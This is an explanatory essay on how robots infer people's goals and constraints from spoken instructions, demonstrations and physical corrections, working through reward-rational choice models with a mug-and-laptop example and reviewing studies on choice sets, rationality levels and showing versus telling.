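# Telling, showing and correcting: natural language as a way to give robots goals and constraints

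## What are the ways of telling a robot what you want?

A learning robot is one whose behaviour a person can change without rewriting its program. The person can tell it in ordinary language what they want, show it an example, or correct it while it moves. Each of these is a channel for conveying intent to the robot. In *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, Chernova and Thomaz (2014) explain that people want such channels because no engineer can program a household robot in advance with everything it will need to know. Every house has its own layout and rules (in one of their examples, a red-handled knife has to stay out of the dishwasher because it would rust), and most residents do not program.

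### One wish, three channels

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a table. An open laptop lies in the middle of the table, and a person sits beside it. The arm's shortest path runs straight over the keyboard, and the person would rather it took another route. Scenes like this are common in this research. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a table, a laptop and a person. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the arm brings a mug down from a cabinet while someone sits nearby.

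A person can say to a robot, "Stay away from the laptop." This tells the robot which object to avoid, but not how far away to stay or whether to pass on the left or the right. People often say less than this. Hwang and colleagues point out that if the person says only "Stay away", the robot cannot tell whether to avoid the laptop, the table or the person.

The person can also take hold of the robot's arm and guide it round the laptop to the far side. This gives the robot a path exact to the centimetre, but not the reason for it. Hwang and colleagues note that the robot could infer from such a curve that it should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or do both, or that people simply like curved movements.

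A person can also let the arm start moving by itself and push it aside when it heads for the keyboard. The push has a direction, a force and a time, and the person uses it to object to something specific the robot was about to do. But it corrects only that part of the movement, and it usually has unintended effects. Because an arm has many joints, shoving it sideways may well tip the mug too. Losey and colleagues warn that a robot that treats every effect of a push as intended will learn things the person never meant.

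### Trajectories, policies and rewards

A trajectory is the sequence of the arm's positions and actions from start to finish in one attempt at the task. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, write it as x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …, where x is the state at each moment and u the command to the motors. A policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, by which the robot chooses its next action from what it observes. The trajectory describes one attempt with the laptop in a particular spot, while the policy also covers what the robot would do if the laptop were somewhere else.

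A reward function is a numerical score for trajectories that stands for what the person wants. Researchers often build it out of features, measurable properties of a situation on which the reward may depend. Hwang and colleagues use five to simulate people's wishes: the distance from the table, from the laptop, from the person and from the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature φ gets a weight θ, and the score is the weighted sum

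R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₅φ₅.

Each weight can be positive, negative or zero, since a person may want the mug near something, want it far away, or not care. Five features with three settings each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Hwang and colleagues use 242 of them, leaving out the one that sets all five weights to zero. Losey and colleagues also subtract a term for the effort the person spends pushing the robot, on the reasonable assumption that people would rather not step in.

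### Showing, correcting, telling

A demonstration is a complete example of the task. Chernova and Thomaz describe several ways to give one. The teacher can steer the robot by remote control, guide its limp arm by hand, or do the task themselves while the robot watches. This last method is often the easiest for the person and the hardest for the robot, which has to translate a human hand's movement into something its gripper can do (roboticists call this the correspondence problem). Guiding the arm by hand largely removes that difficulty, since every movement recorded is one the arm can make. Osa and colleagues mention a smaller drawback of this method, which is that the recording often holds the arm's positions but not the motor commands that would produce them.

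A correction is a change the person makes to the robot's behaviour. The person can correct it physically, by pushing the arm or taking over control, or verbally, by saying "further from the laptop" while the robot is carrying the mug. Bajcsy compares the two in *Sources of human feedback*, a set of university lecture slides. For a push, the engineer picks the features by hand and the robot adjusts their weights. For a spoken correction, a neural network takes in the sentence and the robot's observations and returns a reward for positions and speeds. Both kinds of correction change the reward, which then changes how the robot moves.

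A robot can also learn from other inputs on Bajcsy's list, including comparisons between two attempts, the off-switch, and even the state in which people have left a room. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports an experiment in which people taught a robot arm with demonstrations and corrections given by touch, and with preferences.

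*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) separates instructions from descriptions, using mushroom picking as an example. A guide in the woods who points and says "pick that one" is giving an instruction, which tells the listener what to do now. Sumers and colleagues model an instruction as a partial policy, an action to take in situations where it is available. Where it isn't, a listener who takes the words literally has no guidance, and in their model acts at random. A teacher in a seminar room who explains which colours and markings go with poison is giving a description, which tells the listener what is good, bad or relevant. It gives information about the reward function, which bears on many situations. In the mug example, "go round the left side" is an instruction and "coffee near the laptop is bad" is a description. "Stay away from the laptop" is phrased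 as an instruction but works mostly as a description, because it doesn't specify a movement and still applies tomorrow.

A constraint is a condition that behaviour must not violate, whatever else it achieves. The three tasks in a user study that Bajcsy presents show how easily constraints are confused with preferences: keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, don't go over the laptop. If the last is treated as a strong dislike and given a large negative weight, a sufficiently short path over the laptop may still get the best total score. No finite weight can exactly express "never", because a weighted sum allows gains elsewhere to make up for a violation.

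Finally, grounding is the link from words to particular objects, places, movements and forces. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), a workshop report, describes grounded understanding as associating language with the robot's sensor-based model of its surroundings. The instruction "stay away from the laptop" requires at least two links, one from "the laptop" to a patch of the camera image and one from "away" to a distance in centimetres. The first has a right answer that anyone in the room could check, but the second may not have one until the person sees the arm move.

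### From input to behaviour

A robot can turn what a person supplies into a policy in two main ways. One is to copy the demonstrated actions. The robot collects pairs of situation and action from the demonstrations and fits a function that returns the action for a given situation, much as one would train a program to label photographs. This is called behavioural cloning. Many people call it imitation learning, though Osa and colleagues use that term for both methods. An early success was ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University in which a network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

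The other route, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goal behind the actions. The robot assumes that the person acted more or less well according to some reward function, looks for one that would explain what they did, and then plans its own movements to score highly on it. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this for tasks like driving, where an expert balances several aims at once and would struggle to write down how much each one matters.

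The two routes lead to different behaviour when an object moves. Osa and colleagues describe a person who steers round an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect. A robot that learns from this may keep making the detour when there is no obstacle. Similarly, a mug-carrying arm that has copied a curve round a laptop could keep following it after the laptop has been moved. An arm that has learned "distance from the laptop is good" would plan a new path based on the laptop's current position. Losey and colleagues apply this second route to pushes that a person gives the robot while it is moving. The robot estimates from the push which path the person would have preferred, compares that path's features with those of its planned path, shifts the weights accordingly and replans the rest of the movement. If someone has pushed the arm closer to one table, it then keeps closer to a second table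 as well. The older controllers that Losey and colleagues review yield to the push and then carry on as planned.

A difficulty specific to inferring goals is that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. As an invented example, suppose the direct path scores 0.9 for nearness to the laptop and 0.3 for nearness to the person, while the detour that the person demonstrated scores 0.2 and 0.6.

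| Reward function | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop −1, person 0 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Laptop 0, person +1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Both reward functions give the detour a higher reward, so the demonstration doesn't show which one is right. If the laptop were next to the person, the robot would move the mug to opposite ends of the table depending on which function it used. A few words would be enough to tell it which to use, if it can treat a sentence and a movement as evidence about the same reward. That requires a probability model of how people give feedback.

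Most robots that now take spoken or typed commands were trained to copy demonstrations. A vision-language-action model is a policy trained this way to turn camera images and a sentence into robot actions. Its makers record many demonstrations, attach a sentence to each, and train the network to produce the demonstrator's action from the image and the words. They usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, hoping that what it has learned about laptops and mugs will help it handle them. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Language and Action*, contrast such end-to-end systems with modular ones, in which a language model or a vision-language model works out an intermediate target, such as a grasp point, and a conventional motion planner computes the joint movements. A vision-language-action model relies on both showing and telling, but the showing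 happens earlier, during training, and is usually done by people other than the user. How the robot carries out the user's command depends on those demonstrations and how they were labelled.

### A short history

Telling came before showing and correcting. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes a program that let a user hold a typed conversation about toy blocks with a simulated robot. The robot had one hand and one eye, and its world, shown on a display screen, had no physics. The program could carry out instructions, such as "Pick up a block which is bigger than the one you are holding", and use descriptions, such as "I like blocks which are not red", in later reasoning. When context did not settle what a sentence meant, it asked the user. Grounding, or linking words to objects, was not an obstacle because Winograd had written the blocks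 and their properties into the program, and "the box" could refer to only one object.

Teaching robots by showing them a task developed separately, in factories. Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, date manufacturers' interest to the beginning of the 1980s, when programming industrial robots by hand was tedious and expensive. A worker steered the arm through the job by remote control while the system stored positions and forces. Software then divided the recording into subgoals and simple moves and turned these into if-then rules with terms such as "close-to" and "in contact". Engineers had to specify numerically when an object counted as close, so the vagueness of "stay away" was already a practical problem for people who were not working with language. Later researchers guided the arm by hand and generalised from several demonstrations, where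 earlier systems had replayed one. The field adopted the name "imitation learning" as it began to borrow from biology.

The next step was to have robots learn the link between commands and the world from data, as in *Generalized Grounding Graphs* (2017), a probabilistic framework for understanding commands. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020) states that, in practice, robots have to learn such links where they operate, because the physical world is too complex for anyone to define them all beforehand. It remained unsettled what a robot should turn a sentence into. The systems in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) range from those that translate it into a logical formula or a goal for a planner, through those that produce program code or a picture of the next subgoal, to single networks with no such intermediate step. Engineers can verify formulas, which matters if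 the sentence is a constraint, but Yao and colleagues observe that formulas are laborious to write.

From 2022 on, large language models let robots act on requests without engineers having to program all the necessary knowledge and steps for each task. "Stack the two lightest boxes", an example from Yao and colleagues, requires some knowledge of what boxes weigh, a comparison, and a series of movements in the right order. In some systems, a language model writes code that calls the robot's perception and movement routines. Others are vision-language-action models. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) places these models at the fourth of six levels of autonomy: they understand natural language and manage tasks of several steps under moderate variation, with a person ready to step in on request. The paper argues for replacing them with something more deliberate, which is a motive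 to stress their limits. Still, it reports no system in the literature that works unattended for long stretches across a broad range of tasks, so for now people will still be working beside robots and will have reasons to speak to them or push them.

Language and physical teaching can each convey both goals and movements. In the mug case, "ten centimetres to the left" is language that specifies a movement, while a push that changes how much weight the robot gives to the laptop changes a goal. The common view that language conveys the goal and physical teaching conveys the movement is therefore only partly right. Hwang and colleagues come close to this view when they write that demonstrations show how to act and language specifies what is important. Yao and colleagues similarly assign abstract intent, safety requirements and preferences to language, and patterns of motion to video. But an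 intention has many parts: which object matters and why, the path, the distance, the force, the timing, what must never happen, and whether the wish applies to this mug or to every later one. Comparing the channels therefore means asking which of these parts each one conveys, and how much of that the robot takes up.

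## How can a sentence, a demonstration and a push be evidence of the same goal?

A reward function scores trajectories, but much of the feedback people give a robot, such as saying "Stay away from the laptop" or pressing the off-switch, is not a trajectory. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) therefore treats every kind of feedback as a choice among things the person could have done. The robot assumes that the person probably chose one of the better options given what they want. As in inverse reinforcement learning, it then looks for reward functions that would explain the choice.

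### Options and what they stand for

A designer who wants to interpret feedback this way has to supply two things. The first is the choice set, C, the options the person could have picked. The choice set is explicit when a robot shows someone two attempts and asks which is better. Usually it is implicit, since nobody lists all the ways a person might have guided a robot's arm across a table.

The other is the grounding function, written ψ, which turns each option into a trajectory, or a distribution over trajectories, so that a reward function can score it. With the off-switch, pressing it stands for the path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the rest of the planned path. Someone who presses the switch has therefore told the robot that stopping here is better than carrying on.

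| Channel | Choice set | Grounding function |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every displacement of the arm the person could have caused at that moment | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the displaced point |
| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the sentence, each equally likely |

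A sentence's score is the average reward of all the trajectories that fit it. Most of the difficulty of language is in working out which trajectories fit. Jeon and colleagues treat this set as known and describe finding it, the language grounding problem, as a key difficulty that other researchers work on. To find the trajectories that fit "stay away from the laptop", the robot would already need to know how far away to stay, which the sentence leaves out.

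Jeon and colleagues fit ten kinds of feedback into this scheme, including the state of a room before the robot arrives. Shoes lined up by the door, for example, are evidence of what somebody likes, because that person took the trouble to line them up. Researchers still use the scheme. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and descriptions, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops.

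### A roughly rational person

The next ingredient is a model of how people choose. Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is what the person did, r is a candidate reward function, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option stands for several trajectories, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

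The formula can be justified without relying on psychology. Suppose all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best one by ε on average. The Boltzmann distribution is the probability distribution that fits this fact and assumes nothing else (the one with maximum entropy), and a larger ε means a smaller β. This makes it a reasonable default for an engineer who knows little about the user, but it does not show that people choose this way.

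Finally, the robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

Each reward function starts with a prior probability P(r), gains if it made the observed choice likely, and loses if it did not.

### Three paths and three wishes

Here is the mug and laptop example again, with invented numbers. Path A crosses the laptop, B goes round it on the person's side, and C goes round the far side. The robot considers three things the person might want, gives each a prior of one third, and uses β = 1.

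| What the person wants | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay near the person | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Be quick | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An option worth 2 gets the weight e² ≈ 7.39, an option worth 1 gets e ≈ 2.72, and an option worth 0 gets 1.

Suppose the person demonstrates B. All three paths are in the choice set, so the probability of seeing B is

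- under "avoid the laptop": 7.39 / (1 + 7.39 + 7.39) = 0.468
- under "stay near the person": 7.39 / (1 + 7.39 + 1) = 0.787
- under "be quick": 1 / (7.39 + 1 + 1) = 0.107

The priors are equal, so the robot only has to divide each number by the sum of all three, 1.362. This gives probabilities of 0.34 for the laptop, 0.58 for the person and 0.08 for speed.

Suppose the arm sets off along A by itself and the person pushes it over to B. If the person's only alternative was not to push, the choice set contains only A and B. The push has probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 0.881 under "avoid the laptop", the same under "stay near the person", and 1 / (1 + 7.39) = 0.119 under "be quick". Dividing each by their sum, 1.881, gives the three goals probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

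The arm follows B in both cases, but the robot draws different conclusions. Someone who cares only about the laptop would demonstrate C as often as B, because both paths are equally good. Choosing B is therefore some evidence that the person's side of the table mattered. The push doesn't provide this evidence, because C was not an option.

This depends on how the designer describes a push. Jeon and colleagues call the two-option version an "improvement" and keep the word "correction" for a choice among all possible pushes. If the person could have pushed the arm to the far side, C would be back in the choice set and the push would give the same 0.34, 0.58 and 0.08 as the demonstration. So the model applies the same rule to showing and pushing, and only the list of things the person could have done instead differs.

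Next, the person says "not over the laptop", which fits B and C. They could also have said "stay by me", which fits only B, or "take the short way", which fits only A. Under "stay near the person", the average reward of B and C is (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, so the probabilities of the sentence are

- under "avoid the laptop": 7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1) = 0.468
- under "stay near the person": 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39 + 1) = 0.245
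- under "be quick": 1 / (1 + 1 + 7.39) = 0.107

Dividing by 0.820 gives 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13. The sentence doesn't specify the path, but it is the only one of the three signals that makes the laptop the leading explanation. A person who wanted the mug close by would more likely have said "stay by me". Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that it follows from treating speech as a choice. In their example, a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have told it to.

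The result also depends on which paths the robot counts as fitting the words. If it ruled out B for passing too close to the laptop, only C would fit "not over the laptop", and the same sentence would give 0.69, 0.16 and 0.16.

To combine a push with a sentence, the robot multiplies their probabilities:

- avoid the laptop: 0.881 × 0.468 = 0.412
- stay near the person: 0.881 × 0.245 = 0.216
- be quick: 0.119 × 0.107 = 0.013

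This comes to 0.64, 0.34 and 0.02. The push is the main evidence against "be quick", and the words separate the other two. Jeon and colleagues combined other kinds of feedback for a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They wrote a reward function that worked in two training scenes, but many others fitted those scenes equally well and behaved badly in two new ones. Once they added one improved path and one comparison, every reward function that still fitted the feedback gave the right path in all four scenes.

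### What else could the person have done?

All these numbers depend on the choice set, which the robot cannot observe. Suppose a lamp blocks the far side of the table, so the person could not have demonstrated C. After seeing B, the robot should then consider the laptop and person explanations equally likely, as with the push. A robot that doesn't take the lamp into account will instead favour "stay near the person", because it wrongly assumes the person could have chosen C.

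*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives a supermarket example. A shopper notices only the peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger pack concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

To measure the damage, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes through small grid worlds that contained lava and a goal. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration available to them, while the robot worked from a wrong choice set. The measure was regret, here the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right choice set. In the typical case nothing was lost, since the median regret was zero for every kind of error. The averages differed a lot:

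| How the robot's choice set was wrong | Could the person give the best demonstration? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Missing some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Including extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Including extra options | No | 0.228 |
| Both | No | 2.059 |

The worst single case had a regret of 24.7, with both errors present and the best demonstration unavailable to the person. In one such example, the person has only two routes, both long and through lava, and picks the slightly less bad one. The other routes in the robot's choice set are all shorter and cross less lava, so the robot concludes that the person likes long walks through lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

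The robot also did worse when it made a more natural mistake. One simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the route. The robot wrongly assumed that this person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, which led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, but Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a small one. In their example, someone steering an assistive arm with a joystick wants to keep the coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. If the robot assumes that this person could have produced any trajectory, including ones that spill nothing, it infers that they wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if the person is perfectly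 rational, overestimating the choice set can at worst make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating it can at worst teach the robot nothing.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Freedman and colleagues drew their choice sets at random, and extra options were harmless on average only when the person could give the best demonstration. The coffee drinker can't, so their case belongs in the row with a regret of 0.228. In both papers, problems arise when the robot's list has many options that are better than what the person did and few that are worse.

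Jonnavittula and Losey therefore have the robot generate alternatives that are similar to the person's demonstrations or simpler, for instance by adding noise to the demonstrations. Compared with these alternatives, a cup held at a bad angle looks like an attempt to keep it upright. In simulations and a user study, this approach recovered people's aims better than the baseline methods. Waiting for people to reveal their limits would take too long. With β = 5 and only two kinds of trajectory, tilting the cup and flipping it over, 50 demonstrations give at most a 29% chance of seeing a flip.

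For speech, the choice set is even harder to write down, because no designer can list everything a person might have said. Adding "keep to the far side" to the three sentences in the mug example lowers the probability that "not over the laptop" is about the laptop from 0.57 to 0.50, because a person concerned about the laptop now has another good way to say so.

### When the real reason is not on the list

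The probabilities the robot assigns to the reward functions it considers always add up to one, even if all of those functions are wrong. If the person took path B because of wet paint on the far side, a robot with no feature for paint would still divide its probability among reward functions based on the laptop, the person and speed.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate β along with the reward, whereas most earlier systems fixed β in advance. If the estimated β makes the person look careless under every reward function the robot can represent, the robot may be missing the feature that person cares about.

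In one study, 12 people were asked to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people were told to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature, β was correctly low for every reward function.

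The same instruction from a different starting position exposed the method's main weakness. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well clear of the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence from one of these paths that the person was protecting the laptop. Nothing indicated that a feature was missing, because a feature the robot already had explained the movement well enough.

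Bobu and colleagues compare a person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Pressing straight down is an efficient way to bring a cup closer to the table. A mostly sideways push is inefficient, so it was probably meant to change something else, and the robot learns less from it. In a study with 12 people, this method lowered regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature and made no significant difference when the robot had it. People also reported less unintended learning, although a robot without the relevant feature still didn't learn what they wanted.

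A low β is ambiguous, though. Bobu and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a bad model of how people behave. Giving the robot more features may not help detect a missing one either, because with enough features, some combination will fit almost any single demonstration. It then takes many varied examples to show that no combination fits them all.

### How careful is the person?

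Even with the right options and features, the robot can misjudge how much to trust what it sees. Suppose the person wants to protect the laptop but demonstrates A by mistake. With β = 1, the robot gives "be quick" a probability of 0.82. With β = 3, it gives 0.996, so one mistaken demonstration leaves it nearly certain of the wrong goal.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, also found in simulations that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. They prove that if the person acts perfectly, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the true reward's likelihood shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise guessing low when no accurate estimate of β is available.

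They also argue for a separate β for each kind of feedback. In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations hard, while comparing two paths stayed easy. Fitting β to each person's data improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. There is no reason to expect the same β for speaking a sentence and pushing a heavy robot arm, so a robot that uses one value for both will probably trust one of them too much.

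The best kind of feedback to ask for can depend on β. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people are sufficiently error-prone, the robot learns more from comparisons than from demonstrations, even if β is the same for both. A careless demonstrator can follow many uninformative paths, but a well-chosen comparison limits the person to two useful options.

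People can also take more care over some features than others within a single demonstration. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone so busy keeping a cup upright that they carry it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not mind how close the cup is to the laptop, or they may mind but have had no attention to spare. The paper gives each feature its own β and shows that the demonstrations cannot distinguish these two cases, because when β is close to zero for a feature, any weight on that feature explains the data equally well. The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, says which one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. This recovered people's rewards better than asking about features at random.

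All of this treats mistakes as noise, but some mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead might head for a small reward nearby without noticing a bigger one further off, and a robot using the Boltzmann model would conclude that the person didn't much want the bigger one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model did far more damage than the irrationality itself, since a robot that knew the person's bias could allow for it.

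It is less clear how much errors in the model of the person matter in general. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that small, maliciously chosen biases in behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Hong and Bhatia also identify conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. If those conditions hold for people teaching robots, more accurate models of people will give more accurate inferred rewards.

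### Is the person acting or teaching?

People who know a robot is learning may also choose their actions to teach it. In the mug example, someone who wants to protect the laptop and is simply moving the mug has no reason to prefer B or C. A teacher with the same wish would favour C, because B could look like a wish to stay near the person. If the robot expects a teacher, seeing B therefore leads it to give "stay near the person" a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.58, and "avoid the laptop" 0.29 instead of 0.34. If the person was only moving the mug and wanted to protect the laptop, expecting a teacher makes the robot's estimate less accurate.

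Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to mistake ordinary action for teaching or teaching for ordinary action. They proved that a robot that expects a teacher but is paired with someone merely acting never does better than a robot that expects mere action but is paired with a teacher. They then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. One condition rewarded people only for their own moves, and the other also rewarded them for how well a learner did after watching.

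The robot that expected people merely to act did at least as well even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can also be worse at recovering what they want, as Milli and Dragan show with a constructed case.

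A similar risk arises when people can choose between channels. Multiplying the probabilities of a push and a sentence, as in the mug example, assumes that the two are independent once the person's wish is fixed. But someone who hits the off-switch when they could have pushed the arm also tells the robot that no push seemed good enough. In a simulation with lava, Jeon and colleagues found that a robot learned more when it took the unused channel into account. But the same reasoning led to large errors when the simulated person picked the channel at random, and they advise dropping it for people who choose their channel poorly.

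### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a newer kind of feedback, in which the robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. A push on the arm usually changes several features at once, but if the person moves only the laptop and the arm's movement stays the same, the laptop's new position must be what made the movement acceptable.

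In the mug example, suppose the arm keeps to path A and the person slides the laptop out of its way. If their goal is to avoid the laptop, this edit raises A's value from 0 to 2 and has probability 0.881. If their goal is closeness or speed, A's value doesn't change and the edit has probability 0.5. The edit alone therefore gives laptop avoidance a probability of 0.47, and closeness and speed 0.27 each. The push from A to B had left laptop avoidance and closeness tied, and adding the edit puts laptop avoidance ahead, 0.61 to 0.35.

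Ngui and colleagues train a neural network on sequences of states running from bad to good, without listing choice sets explicitly. Their formula for paired comparisons amounts to the Boltzmann model with two options. In one test, an irrelevant cup stood next to the laptop that mattered. When trained on movements of the arm, none of their models identified the laptop as the problem, and all of them penalized the area around both objects. When the examples showed the laptop being moved away, a model with hand-built measures of the arm's position relative to each object came close to the right answer. Models that had to learn these relations penalized too wide an area.

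The researchers made all the examples themselves in a virtual scene. They have not yet studied which objects ordinary users would move, or when those users would rather move the arm. Editing the scene also doesn't specify the robot's speed or posture, so people would still have to push the arm or speak to change those.

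## What can words convey that a demonstration cannot?

A robot can treat a sentence and a demonstration as evidence about the same reward function, but the two convey different information. A demonstration is a single example, and the learner has to guess the rule behind it. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with chess. A teacher can drag a rook along a row and then along a column, but a beginner who watches still has to work out whether other rooks move the same way and whether the move works only from the corner where this rook started. The sentence "Rooks move along rows and columns" answers both questions.

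Words also let a person choose how widely a rule applies. "Keep this mug away from that laptop" and "keep drinks away from electronics" call for the same movement when the robot is carrying that mug near that laptop, so the robot could not learn from a single demonstration which one the person meant. A person can also talk about things that are not in the room, whereas a demonstration needs the object itself. For example, a mushroom guide can warn a beginner about a poisonous species without having one to hand.

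### Teaching a rule to a stranger

To test whether people learn more from words, Sumers and colleagues had 416 people play an online game in pairs. The learner moved a figure round a screen with five objects in each corner. Every object was pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which makes eight kinds. Each object was worth plus or minus one point. The learner could see the objects but not their values. The teacher could see both but couldn't collect anything.

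In each round the learner had 30 seconds to study the screen and 8 seconds to collect objects. Half of the teachers then typed messages to the learner, and the other half replayed the same level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to say what each of the eight kinds of object was worth.

The researchers varied the rule that decided which objects were good. The easiest version depended on a single feature, such as colour. The middle version depended on two features together, as in the message "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The hardest depended on all three features. These versions score 1, 4 and 6 on the researchers' scale, which roughly counts the terms in the shortest logical formula for a rule.

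Learners did worse on harder rules with both kinds of teaching, but the drop was steeper with demonstrations. The paper's regression coefficients imply that the odds of getting an object right were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations for the easiest rules, about 2.3 times as high for the middle rules, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest.

### Why learners simplify what they see

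Suppose the good objects are the solid pink ones and the hollow blue ones, and the nearest corner holds only pink objects. The teacher takes the solid ones and leaves the hollow ones. The simplest rule that fits the demonstration is "solid is good", which is right about all four pink kinds and wrong about all four blue kinds.

A more varied corner would help the learner narrow down the rule, but not enough. Each of the eight kinds of object can be good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the corner holds five kinds and the learner notices every object the teacher takes or leaves, three kinds remain unseen and 2³ = 8 rules still fit. The message about filled pink and hollow blue shapes leaves only one rule.

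Sumers and colleagues expected learners to fill such gaps with a rule that uses few features, and found that they did. People who had watched demonstrations reported simpler rules than people who had read messages, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups simplified the hardest rules, but it was mainly those who had watched demonstrations who simplified the rules of middle difficulty. Teachers may have contributed to this by settling for a "good enough" rule that earns the learner most of the points.

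Preferring simple rules is sensible when several rules fit the demonstrations. In Bayesian terms, this preference is a prior. A robot that has seen only a few demonstrations must also rely on its prior, and if the person's actual wish is complicated, a prior for simplicity will lead the robot to the wrong rule.

### When teacher and learner see different things

The message about filled pink shapes only works if both people can see the shapes' colour and whether they are filled. In a second experiment, with 568 people, the researchers hid the objects' features from half of the teachers, who could see where the good and bad objects were but not what they looked like. The researchers also dropped the hardest rules but otherwise kept the game the same.

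This hurt the teachers who wrote messages far more than those who gave demonstrations. Without colours and shapes to refer to, they described positions and what the learner had just done, in messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". Messages like this apply to only one screen, because the next has different objects in different places. Even with the easiest rules, pairs who used messages scored fewer points over the game than pairs who used demonstrations. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round, so the information could be put into words, but few people would go to that trouble.

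Demonstrators hardly needed to know what the objects looked like. In 75% of the demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430), the teacher got the highest possible score, and this share did not differ significantly between conditions. The learner then had to work out what the collected objects had in common. With the middle rules, teachers who gave demonstrations found the game easy, but their learners found it hard.

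An earlier study with a similar game, by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, shows how large this effect can be. Here 164 pairs collected objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles were good, triangles worthless and squares bad, and the colour determined how good or bad. The learners' mean scores were:

| | Teacher sees the colours and shapes | Teacher sees only the points |
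|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who could not see the colours and shapes did not help on average. People who played alone but could see the points averaged 168, so no kind of teaching came close to passing on everything the teacher knew.

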